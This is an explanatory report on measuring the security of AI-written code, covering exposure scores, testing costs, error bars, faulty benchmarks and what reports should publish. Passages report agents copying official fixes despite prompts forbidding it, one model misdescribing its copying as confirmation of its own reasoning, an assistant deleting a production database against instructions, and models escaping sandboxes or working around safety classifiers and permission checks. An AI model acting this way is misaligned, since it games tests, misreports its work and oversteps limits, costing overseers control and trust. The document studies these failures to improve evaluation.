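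In the first row, whether a user gets secure code depends on the wording, while in the second the wording makes no difference. Both rows have the same score because Prompt Exposure depends only on the average chance when severity is constant. The score therefore includes rewordings but doesn't measure how much the chance of vulnerable code varies between them. CodeLlama 34B scored 4.9 on the greeting page, but that score doesn't reveal that one wording always produced vulnerable code and another never did. An evaluator can solve this by publishing the lowest and highest chance across wordings next to the score.

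CodeQL's mistakes also affect the measured vulnerability rates. Vallez and colleagues note that it looks for specific patterns, which may not appear in the code that a reworded prompt produces. Rewording could then change CodeQL's result without changing whether the program is safe. Answer matching has the same problem, and tests that attack the running program mostly avoid it.

### Model Exposure and a reversed ranking

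Model Exposure (ME) takes the same kind of exponential average over all the tasks in a benchmark. If there are *K* tasks,

$$\text{ME} = \log_b\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x=1}^{K} b^{\,\text{PE}_x}\right)$$

Vallez and colleagues calculated it for seven models on 17 Python tasks, using base 2. The third column below is derived from their results. It averages the chance of vulnerable code times the likelihood of the wording over all tasks, without any severity weights. Lower is better in every column:

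| Model | Vulnerable share of valid programs | Average without severity weights | Model Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-2 | 0.14 | 0.065 | 4.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.15 | 0.075 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.18 | 0.083 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.18 | 0.089 | 4.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.24 | 0.135 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.27 | 0.114 | 4.7 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 0.32 | 0.084 | 3.9 |

CodeLlama 70B has the highest share of vulnerable programs but the best Model Exposure score. Vallez and colleagues explain that many of its flaws were cross-site scripting, the least severe type in the study.

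Severity can't be the whole explanation, because CodeLlama 70B moves from last place to fourth even without severity weights. Invalid programs may account for part of this move. The share in the second column excludes them, whereas Prompt Exposure treats a wording with no valid programs as perfectly safe. A model that often failed to return usable code could therefore have a high share of vulnerable programs but still do well on Prompt Exposure. The likelihood weights may also have helped CodeLlama 70B, if its flaws came mostly from unusual wordings.

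CodeLlama 70B's lead is also very small. The individual task scores put it at about 3.93, compared with 3.96 for StarCoder-2 and 3.99 for Qwen2.5-Coder. All the models did almost equally badly on one path-traversal task, which contributes about half of CodeLlama 70B's total before the logarithm is taken. The order also depends on the base. The task scores that Vallez and colleagues list for base 10 imply that StarCoder-2 would come first, although rounding leaves some doubt.

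### Which ranking a buyer should use

The share of vulnerable programs is useful to a team that reviews all its code and wants to know how many flaws its reviewers will have to catch. Model Exposure is meant for a buyer who cares more about the damage from flaws that get through. It is a good guide only if its severity weights, which rest on several assumptions, match the buyer's risks.

One assumption is that each weakness type has a typical severity, but two vulnerabilities of the same type can have very different CVSS scores. Vallez and colleagues add that published vulnerabilities tend to be more serious than unpublished ones, so the typical scores are probably too high.

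The weights also assume that damage grows exponentially with the CVSS score. With base 2, one unsafe deserialization flaw counts as much as five cross-site scripting flaws. With base 10 and the same severities, it would count as much as 250 cross-site scripting flaws. Insurance researchers often make this kind of assumption, but many security practitioners object that CVSS indicates how urgently to fix a flaw, not how much money it will cost.

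The weights are the same for every buyer. Cross-site scripting has the lowest weight, but it could be the most serious flaw on the list for a company whose customers log in through a website. It hardly matters for a script that never produces a web page.

The results for individual weakness types are therefore more useful than either ranking. StarCoder-2 scored 3.4 and 0 on the two cross-site scripting tasks, while CodeLlama 70B scored 4.7 and 4.2. On the task where an attacker could insert a system command, StarCoder-2 scored 6.0 and CodeLlama 70B scored 2.2. StarCoder-2 therefore looks safer for building web pages, and CodeLlama 70B for scripts that run system commands. These differences are based on only one or two tasks per type, so they are a reason for buyers to test further on their own kind of work.

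Neither ranking accounts for whether the programs work. A buyer can instead run functional and security tests on several wordings of each task and compare how often each model's programs pass both, on average and for the worst wording.

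## What a fuller battery costs and how it goes wrong

Testing several wordings of every task, and running each wording more than once, multiplies the number of runs. LSCBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 450 tasks. Testing six wordings of each (the original and five rewordings) five times takes 13,500 runs per model instead of 450.

According to Haynes, a full Endor Labs run on SusVibes in September 2026 cost $672 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $1,116 with Claude Opus 5. If each run covered all 200 tasks, that is $3.36 and $5.58 per task. At those prices, 450 single-task runs would cost about $1,500 to $2,500, and 13,500 would cost about $45,000 to $75,000. Doing 13,500 runs on each of six models would cost about $270,000 to $450,000.

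The actual cost could be higher. Compagna (2026) puts the total cost of Fable 5.1's run at about a third of Opus 5's when retries are included, which would bring Opus 5 to roughly $2,000 per run and $136,000 for the full design. Costs could also rise because many LSCBench tasks require far more code than those in SusVibes.

Most of the money is spent on reading, because the agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at every step. Opus 5 read about 144 tokens from this record for each one it wrote, and it made 75 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Fable 5.1. Limiting time or spending saves money but can also change the score. Compagna found that a default limit of $5 per task had cut off 41 of the 200 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent. Endor then let agents resume, with a limit of up to $15. An evaluator should publish the limit and count the attempts it cut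 off separately from wrong answers.

### Cutting the number of runs

Researchers have shrunk some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). This reduction keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. It preserves the ranking but not the vulnerability rate, because the remaining tasks are no longer typical of the benchmark. A random subset avoids this bias.

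For example, an evaluator could run all 450 tasks once in the original wording, then draw 100 at random, each from a different vulnerability, and repeat those until each has three runs in each of six wordings, counting the first run. That takes 2,150 runs, or about $7,200 to $12,000 per model. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. If the result changes with the wording on 20% of the sampled tasks, the 95% interval for that share is about ±8 points.

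Evaluators can also concentrate repeat runs on the tasks where they are most useful. Compagna ran 20 representative tasks ten times each and found that a few borderline tasks caused most of the variation. An evaluator could run each task twice and continue to five runs only if the results differ. Some unstable tasks will give the same result twice by luck, but the evaluator can estimate how many by also continuing to five runs on a random quarter of the tasks whose results match. If four fifths of the tasks match, this plan averages 3.2 runs per task instead of 5.

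Testing can stop early once the buyer has enough evidence to decide. If a company requires a joint pass rate of 50% and a model passes 25 of the first 100 randomly ordered tasks, the other 350 are unlikely to change the decision. The evaluator should set the stopping rule in advance. Someone who compares two equally good models at five evenly spaced points in the testing and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level will find a false difference about 14% of the time.

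### How precise the scores are

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those it could have included, so its scores have a margin of error. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 450 tasks and a joint pass rate of 25%, the margin is 4 percentage points.

LSCBench's tasks aren't independent, because each vulnerability appears in three of them. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for none of the three tasks in 93 cases, for one in 19, for two in 20 and for all three in 18. If the tasks were independent, about 63 vulnerabilities would have no successes and only two would have three. The right calculation treats each vulnerability as one observation. If *s* is the standard deviation of the number of successes per vulnerability, here 1.09, the standard error of the joint pass rate is

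$$\frac{s}{3\sqrt{150}} = 0.030$$

The margin is then 5.8 points, so the interval runs from about 19% to 31%. The 450 tasks give about as much information as 215 independent ones.

The same problem arises whenever an evaluator makes several tasks from one source. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 201 tasks built from 47 templates, and it resamples whole templates instead of tasks when computing its statistics. Rewordings and repeat runs of a task likewise belong in one group with the original. They reduce the error from wording and chance, but halving the error from the choice of vulnerabilities takes four times as many vulnerabilities.

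Two models tested on the same tasks need a paired comparison, which looks at the tasks where their results differ. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both succeeded on 62 LSCBench tasks, while Fable 5 alone succeeded on 51 and Sol alone on 49. The difference is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points even before allowing for shared vulnerabilities, so the test gives no reason to prefer either model. The top four agents are within four points of each other and probably can't be ranked. The test can still distinguish some models. Kimi-K3 scored 8.7 points below Fable 5, which is more than the margin of about 7 points calculated by treating the two scores as separate samples.

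Few benchmarks report this kind of analysis. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

### Agents that look up the fix

Larger samples don't help if the scores don't measure the intended skill. In the first version of SusVibes, each task came with the project's full history, including the official fix. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 copied the fix from that history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the prompt forbade it. Its joint pass rate fell from 64% to 1.5% when Endor counted the copied solutions as failures.

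The corrected figure isn't a fair measure of the model either, since the model might have solved some of those 163 tasks on its own. A reliable score requires a new run without access to the fix. In Cursor, the same model had a joint pass rate of 7.8%.

After Endor hid the history and blocked the commands that read it, some agents downloaded the repaired files from GitHub instead. Later, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the library it was supposed to repair and copied a function character for character. The model wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already worked out, but Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, found no such reasoning earlier in the transcript.

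A sudden jump in security scores is one sign of copying. The three highest security scores on the public SusVibes leaderboard were between 36.5% and 48%, and Endor's checks reduced them to between 1.5% and 5.5%. Other signs are history commands in the transcript and patches that match the official one exactly. Endor also uses 21 tasks as traps because their tests require an unguessable error message, so an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer.

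Evaluators can prevent this by removing the history and any installed copies, as Wu and colleagues did, and by blocking internet access. Clear rules also help. Copying from history and the web became rare after Endor listed the forbidden methods in the prompt. Someone still has to check the transcripts. Compagna (2026) reports that the software flagged 16 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and that the review cleared all of them. The problem can also be small. The US standards agency NIST ran a similar search of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified and found that OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks.

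### Faulty tests and answer keys

A test that matches text can reject a good answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. It found that 21.7% of the reviewed failures were acceptable in WebArena, which compares answers with expected text. None of 24 verdicts was wrong in WorkArena, where software checks the state of the records the agent was supposed to change. Text matching can also let a vulnerable program pass a security test.

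Answer keys can be wrong even when the matching works. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The correct total is $402 + $306 = $708, but the answer key lists $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026).

Such errors can affect much of a benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, accuracy rose considerably and agents' confidence matched their results better, but consistency didn't reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time if the answer key is wrong, so repeat runs won't reveal the error.

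A better sign is that strong models all fail the same task with the same answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined failures on a test of building data pipelines. In one case, the agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441 and was marked wrong because the answer key had 4.41, though nothing in the task indicated that the answer should be a percentage. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 involved at least one benchmark error, though 55 of those also involved an error by the agent. Correcting the benchmark raised the score from 22.7% to 32.5%.

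Reviewers tend to look for benchmark errors in failed attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes giving language models the transcript, rules and answer key of a failed τ-bench run and asking whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This is cheap, but it finds only errors that lower scores. An evaluator should also review some passes, since lenient tests are common. *Veritas* (2026) reports that an agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 of τ²-bench's airline tasks. The official tests for a sample of Terminal-Bench tasks accepted about a third of near-miss solutions.

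Running the official solution and an empty one before testing any model catches many of these faults and shows whether the benchmark works on the evaluator's own computers. In the *Veritas* experiments, the official solution failed on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, which the study attributes to its own setup. Running the official solution several times also helps, because some tasks give inconsistent results. Two tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave different verdicts on repeated checks, and a stability test would count that variation against the model.

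The rule that turns test results into a verdict can also be wrong. In a SusVibes task for the image library Pillow, Endor's software allowed up to three failed tests, because some of the project's tests were known to fail. It counted one program as secure even though the program had failed two tests, including the task's only security test. The scoring should check the security tests by name.

### Rewordings and model judges

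If a rewording changes the task, nearly all models usually do worse on it. In a security test, a rewording can also give away the answer. For example, one LSCBench task asks for a function that reads a file from a given address. A rewording that says "read the permitted file" hints that the function should check whether access is allowed. A sudden improvement on that version would suggest that models had picked up the hint.

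Checking for these changes takes a lot of work, because a function task in LSCBench comes with about 250 lines of instructions. Five rewordings of all 450 tasks make 2,250 documents, which would take 750 hours to review at 20 minutes each. The plan with 100 reworded tasks would reduce that to about 167 hours, and this reduction may be a larger saving than the one on computing.

A language model that grades answers can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes this in LiveMCPBench, where a model writes the grading criteria, another step applies them, and both steps vary from run to run. Evaluators can detect this variation by regrading a sample of saved answers. Fixing the criteria in advance removes one source of it, and comparing the verdicts with those of human experts shows whether a consistent judge is also correct. In security evaluations, a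 model judge is better kept for questions that no test can settle. Endor, for example, uses one to decide whether a flagged attempt copied the fix.

### Leaked tasks and training to the test

Models can also reproduce a fix from their training data. In June, Compagna reported that 137 of 182 confirmed cases of copying on Endor's leaderboard involved recall, and only six involved copies left in the workspace. The evidence was long comments repeated word for word, identical typos, and vulnerability ID numbers that were not in the prompt.

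Endor counts recall as cheating, which is debatable, since a programmer who remembers a safe solution is expected to use it and the customer gets secure code either way. But the score should predict how a model handles new code, and a remembered patch is weak evidence of that. Recall can also lower a security score, since models on LSCBench sometimes reproduced the original flaw.

New or private tasks are the best remedy for memorisation. Experts built 35 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities from their own companies' Java software, and the other 115 are public. On the private tasks, Fable 5 had a joint pass rate of 34% and GPT-5.6-Sol 16%. On the public ones, the published figures imply about 22% for Fable 5 and 27% for Sol, which reverses the order. Memorisation may explain the reversal, but the two sets also differ in language and types of weakness, and 35 vulnerabilities is a small sample.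 A cleaner comparison would use public and private tasks with the same languages and types of weakness. Endor and SusVibes are also considering renaming variables and rearranging code so that models don't recognise a project.

Developers may also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. This does some good if the model learns to check file paths everywhere, but if it learns only the patterns in the benchmark, its score rises while its other code stays as vulnerable as before. A gain on the public tasks without a similar gain on hidden ones suggests that the model learned only the patterns. This comparison requires hidden tasks, which a 2024 review found were missing from seven of 17 agent benchmarks.

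Some benchmarks can be gamed even without training. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) cites UC Berkeley research in which exploits earned near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task. Developers should therefore have an agent try to raise the score by any means available before they publish a benchmark, and fix any flaws it finds.

### Why security tests age

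Security tests go out of date faster than functional tests because attackers find new methods, while a functional test can stay useful for as long as people want the same function. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks from across AI safety, a wider field than code security, and found that 170 test only risks that are already known and defined. Only two test for wholly unforeseen risks.

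The median LSCBench task has five security tests, all aimed at one known vulnerability, so a program could pass them all and still contain a different flaw. As Sun and colleagues also note, attack tests set only an upper limit on security. A low joint pass rate is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a high one is of safety.

Security benchmarks also leave out some weaknesses. The non-profit OWASP includes software supply chain failures in its 2025 list of the main risks to web applications. SusVibes has no tasks on them, so an agent could add a compromised package to a project without affecting its security score. LSCBench covers 21 of the 25 weakness types on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous ones, but that list, like OWASP's, changes over time.

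BIML, a research institute for machine learning security, concludes from problems like these that no benchmark can measure security. It recommends judging how an organisation builds and checks its systems, an approach that software companies adopted after years of relying on simulated attacks. This is a good reason not to treat a passed benchmark as proof that a model is secure. But a buyer choosing between two models today can still learn something from how often each repeats known mistakes.

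To keep a benchmark current, evaluators have to add new attacks, repair faulty tests and update the software that the tasks depend on. Every change makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. When Endor revised its checks in June, the joint pass rate of Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor fell by 4.5 points and that of GPT-5.4 in Codex rose by 4.5. Shifts of this size can reorder the leading models, so evaluators have to give each score a version number and retest or regrade older models after a major revision. Running LSCBench once more on six models would cost about $9,000 to $15,000 at Endor's prices.

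### Who does the work and who pays

Labor may cost more than computing when building a new security benchmark. The five security experts behind LSCBench, each with at least three years in industry, took 20 to 45 minutes per vulnerability to review the task descriptions. For the 267 vulnerabilities that reached this step, that is 89 to 200 hours, or $9,000 to $20,000 at the $100 an hour that Haynes assumes for an engineer. Building the vulnerable Java applications and rewriting the tests probably took much longer.

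A large AI developer can easily afford all this, but few independent groups can. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks with one run per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs per task would raise the cost to $320,000, and reports that the leaderboard has stopped adding models while it works on reliability.

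Groups that do publish such tests often depend on companies with an interest in the results. Rabanser and colleagues received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models they tested, as well as university and philanthropic funding. Alibaba's Qwen team supplied the computing for LSCBench. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but it makes outside checks more important.

Sharing complete records of each run would make results cheaper to check and save others from paying to repeat the runs. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has created a common format for these records. But full records of security tests contain the tasks and working solutions, which could end up in the training data of future models. Evaluators could publish the records for a random part of the benchmark, let auditors see the rest privately, and release everything once they retire the tasks.

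## Reporting several measures so that a reader can choose a model

Measures other than correctness are worth adding to a benchmark only if they can change which model a reader chooses. If one model is better on every measure, a correctness score alone leads to the same choice. On the leaderboard that Endor Labs (2026) launched in April, the winner depended on the measure. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, but Codex with GPT-5.4 completed more than twice as many securely as Cursor did.

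### HELM

The best-known attempt to report many measures together is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2022. They tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. Where possible, they scored the models on seven measures in each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of these scenarios, so many published scores weren't comparable. HELM raised the average to 96%.

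Applying every measure to the same scenarios shows whether a second measure adds information to the first. In HELM, accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated. Part of this correlation comes from how HELM scored robustness. It used a model's worst result across several versions of each question, so a model that fails most questions in their original form will also score poorly on robustness. The joint pass rate depends on the functional pass rate in a similar way.

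The Stanford group later split capability and safety into separate leaderboards with different tasks. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, ranks models by their average score on five benchmarks. Some more specialised work still uses the idea of a broad profile. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, name HELM as an inspiration for dividing agent reliability into several measures.

### What testers and developers publish now

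Public leaderboards can include measures other than performance. Artificial Analysis publishes how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

A report has to give the guessing rate alongside accuracy, just as it has to give a conditional vulnerability rate alongside a functional pass rate. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives 15 wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses on a quarter of the rest gives 20, even though its guessing rate is lower.

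A buyer choosing a model for coding has to combine several sources. Endor's leaderboard gives the share of solutions that work and the share that are both working and secure, and Veracode reports security by weakness type. The public dashboard by Rabanser and colleagues covers repeated runs and reworded prompts, but on web research and customer service tasks rather than code. A buyer can learn from these sources how often Claude Fable 5.1 writes working and secure code, and how consistently GPT-5.5 changes airline bookings, but not how consistently either model writes secure code.

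Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes four capability tests, all of which measure how well the model finds vulnerabilities or turns them into working attacks. A part headed "Secure and defensive coding" reports how often Anthropic's safeguards wrongly blocked defensive work. The card's table of contents lists no test for flaws in code the model writes on ordinary requests, and none that uses reworded prompts.

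The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also emphasizes attack skills and safeguards. So does the card for the 5.2 models, judging by Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra covered cybersecurity skills but gave no vulnerability rate for the code Astra writes.

### Hacking skill and insecure output

A test of hacking skill measures whether a model can find or exploit a flaw, while a test of insecure output measures whether the model introduces flaws when it writes ordinary software. A high score on the hacking test is useful to a company that wants to audit its code, but it also raises concerns about misuse. It doesn't show how securely the model programs when nobody mentions security.

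Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Fable 5.2 wrote code that was both working and secure for only 36.9% of tasks in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Endor removed 63 solutions that the model had memorized in training, but a buyer who took the 89.6% figure to mean that the model writes secure code would be badly misled.

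The hacking tests include repeat runs, but Anthropic reports the results only as totals. In a test on the Firefox browser, models had five attempts at building an attack from each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Mythos 5.1's five failures were spread over one to five groups, so its pass^5, the share of groups in which all five attempts succeeded, must be between 90% and 98%. For Opus 5, it could be anywhere from 0% to 52%. Publishing the number of successes for each group would give the exact figures without any more runs. The card does say that Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across repeated interviews.

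### One number or a profile

An evaluator with several measures can combine them into one score or publish them side by side as a profile. Suppose that two models have these results, with consistency calculated from whether each program passes both its functional and its security tests:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 90% | 75% |
| Joint pass rate | 30% | 45% |
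| Outcome consistency, out of 100 | 50 | 70 |

A weighted average of the three rows gives a different winner depending on the weights:

| Weights for functional, joint and consistency | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 60%, 20% and 20% | 70 | 68 |

If joint pass rate and consistency share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the functional pass rate has more than about 54% of the weight. A reader can't tell from the test results whether that is too much. Working code also affects the average more than the functional pass rate's weight suggests, because a program has to work to count toward the joint pass rate as well.

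It is easier to think about what the programs are worth. Let a working and secure program be worth 1, a program that doesn't work 0, and one that works but is vulnerable *v*. Leaving consistency aside, the average value per 100 requests is

$$A = 30 + 60v \qquad B = 45 + 30v$$

A is the better choice only if *v* is above 0.5. For a prototype that runs on one isolated laptop, a vulnerable program may be worth almost as much as a secure one, so A is better. On a public website, *v* could be negative, since a break-in may cost more than the program ever earned, and B is then clearly better. Both buyers can do this calculation from the profile, whereas a combined score already has a value of *v* built in.

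Combined scores can also hide changes that cancel out. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 and also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often. Anthropic's net score was about the same for both. A reader might prefer the newer model if they check every answer, but the older one if they can't. The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking, as Model Exposure did when it moved CodeLlama 70B from last place to first.

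A single number is easy to use and limits cherry-picking. If a leaderboard has ten columns and the models are close, almost every company can advertise a column in which it leads. Publishing every measure in a fixed order partly solves this problem. An evaluator who also wants an overall score can publish the weights before testing and let readers change them. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally by default, but advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

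Even a profile can mislead if the percentages have different denominators. Endor Labs' best joint pass rate was 17.3%, by Codex with GPT-5.4, which had a functional pass rate of 62.6%. About 45% of its solutions worked but were vulnerable, and another 37% didn't work. Endor Labs' April announcement said the 17.3% rate left over 80% of outputs vulnerable, but that figure includes the solutions that didn't work. Reports can prevent this mistake by giving three counts: tasks attempted, programs that worked, and programs that worked and were secure. Readers can then calculate every rate themselves.

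### Minimum thresholds

A buyer can often avoid weighting the measures by setting a minimum standard. A company that puts generated code on a public website might decide that its reviewers can cope only if no more than half of the working programs are vulnerable. The rate is 67% for A and 40% for B, so only B qualifies. A team building throwaway prototypes might require a functional pass rate of 80%, which only A reaches.

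A company that needs both would have to reject both models. This is an important advantage of thresholds, because a weighted average always ranks one model first, even when none is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service.

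A weakness of thresholds is that a tiny difference can decide the result. Suppose a buyer requires a joint pass rate of 40% and B scores 45%. With a margin of error of 5.8 points, as in LSCBench, B's true rate could be as low as 39%. For a high-stakes use, the buyer should check whether the lower end of the interval meets the threshold and run more tasks if it doesn't.

When several models qualify, the buyer can choose among them by price or speed. In Endor Labs' November results, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both had a joint pass rate of 36.9%, but the run with Fable 5.2 cost 72% less and took a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2. Fable 5.2 is clearly the better choice for a buyer whose only firm requirement is security.

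### Rare but severe failures

An average can hide failures that are rare but very harmful. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If an agent does something like this once in every 1,000 tasks, its safety score falls from 100 to 99.9. If that score is one of four with equal weight, the overall average falls by 0.025 points, and a gain of 0.1 points in the functional pass rate cancels out the loss. Few companies would accept that trade. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score.

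A separate safety score can still hide severe failures if it multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are. One disaster per hundred tasks would then count the same as four violations per hundred, each a quarter as serious. It is better to publish the number of failures at each severity level, with a short description of the worst ones.

Small tests can't show that severe failures are rare. If none occurs in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Finding no failures in 450 tasks is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.67%, or almost seven failures in 1,000 tasks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no failures.

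Tests designed to create opportunities for a particular failure need fewer runs to find it. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the agent), most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a model would escape in ordinary work.

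Monitoring real use can help estimate how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such figures include only what the monitors caught, and a buyer can get them only after someone has used the model.

### A minimal report

A report on a coding model needs at least six items. Their importance depends on whether a person reviews the code before it has any effect:

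| Item | What to publish | With a reviewed assistant | With an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and joint pass rates | The three counts behind them | Estimates how many flaws reviewers must catch | Estimates how many flaws will go live |
| Results by weakness type | Successes and number of tasks for each type, beside the previous version's | Helps reviewers decide where to look | Helps decide which jobs to withhold |
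| Repeat-run consistency | Share of tasks solved on every run, and the number of runs | Less important, since the user can try again | Essential |
| Spread over rewordings | Average, best and worst wording | Important if many people write prompts | Important if requests come from outside |
| Error bars | 95% intervals that group related tasks | Needed to compare similar models | Needed to check minimum thresholds |
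| Agent software and settings | Versions, prompts, tools, effort and spending limits | Needed to match the test to the buyer's setup | The same, plus permissions |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. But reviewers can easily miss code vulnerabilities that functional tests don't reveal, so the joint pass rate matters even when people review the assistant's code.

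Greater autonomy makes some measures more important, but not all. An unattended agent that receives the same prompt every night needs to produce good results on every run, but its sensitivity to other wordings hardly matters. An assistant used by 500 programmers receives the same request in many wordings, so its buyer may care more about how much results vary across wordings than across repeat runs.

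Results by weakness type are most useful when shown beside the previous version's results. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that developers publish this comparison, since an overall gain can hide a regression. Gains can also be concentrated in one weakness type, as with cross-site scripting in Veracode's October results. TechRadar reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that models made little progress on log injection, where they have to follow data through several functions. A company that relies on its logs as evidence would therefore benefit little from the higher average.

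The software around a model can affect its results as much as a new model release. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code more often in Cursor than in Claude Code, and Endor Labs found that its functional pass rate was also 12.8 points higher in Cursor. Endor attributes the difference mainly to better patches rather than extra time. A result labelled only "Claude Fable 5" would be of little use to a customer of either product.

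Settings can even change which model answers. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually responds instead. Some coding tasks could trigger these safeguards, especially if they mention attacks or known vulnerabilities. The score may then combine results from both models, so an evaluator should report how many tasks were passed to another model.

The report should also give the number of discarded attempts. Fable 5.2's functional pass rate on Endor's tasks was 64.8%, compared with the 87.2% Endor published for Fable 5.1. Endor discarded 63 solutions, more than enough to account for the difference of about 40 tasks. Discarding them also affected the conditional vulnerability rate, which appears to have fallen from about 58% to 43%. Nobody can tell whether the model's new code is safer without knowing how it would have solved those tasks from scratch.

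Every report needs a date and a description of what would make it outdated. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. A buyer can keep a small set of security tests and rerun them before each upgrade. An unattended agent should stay on the old version until the new one has passed.
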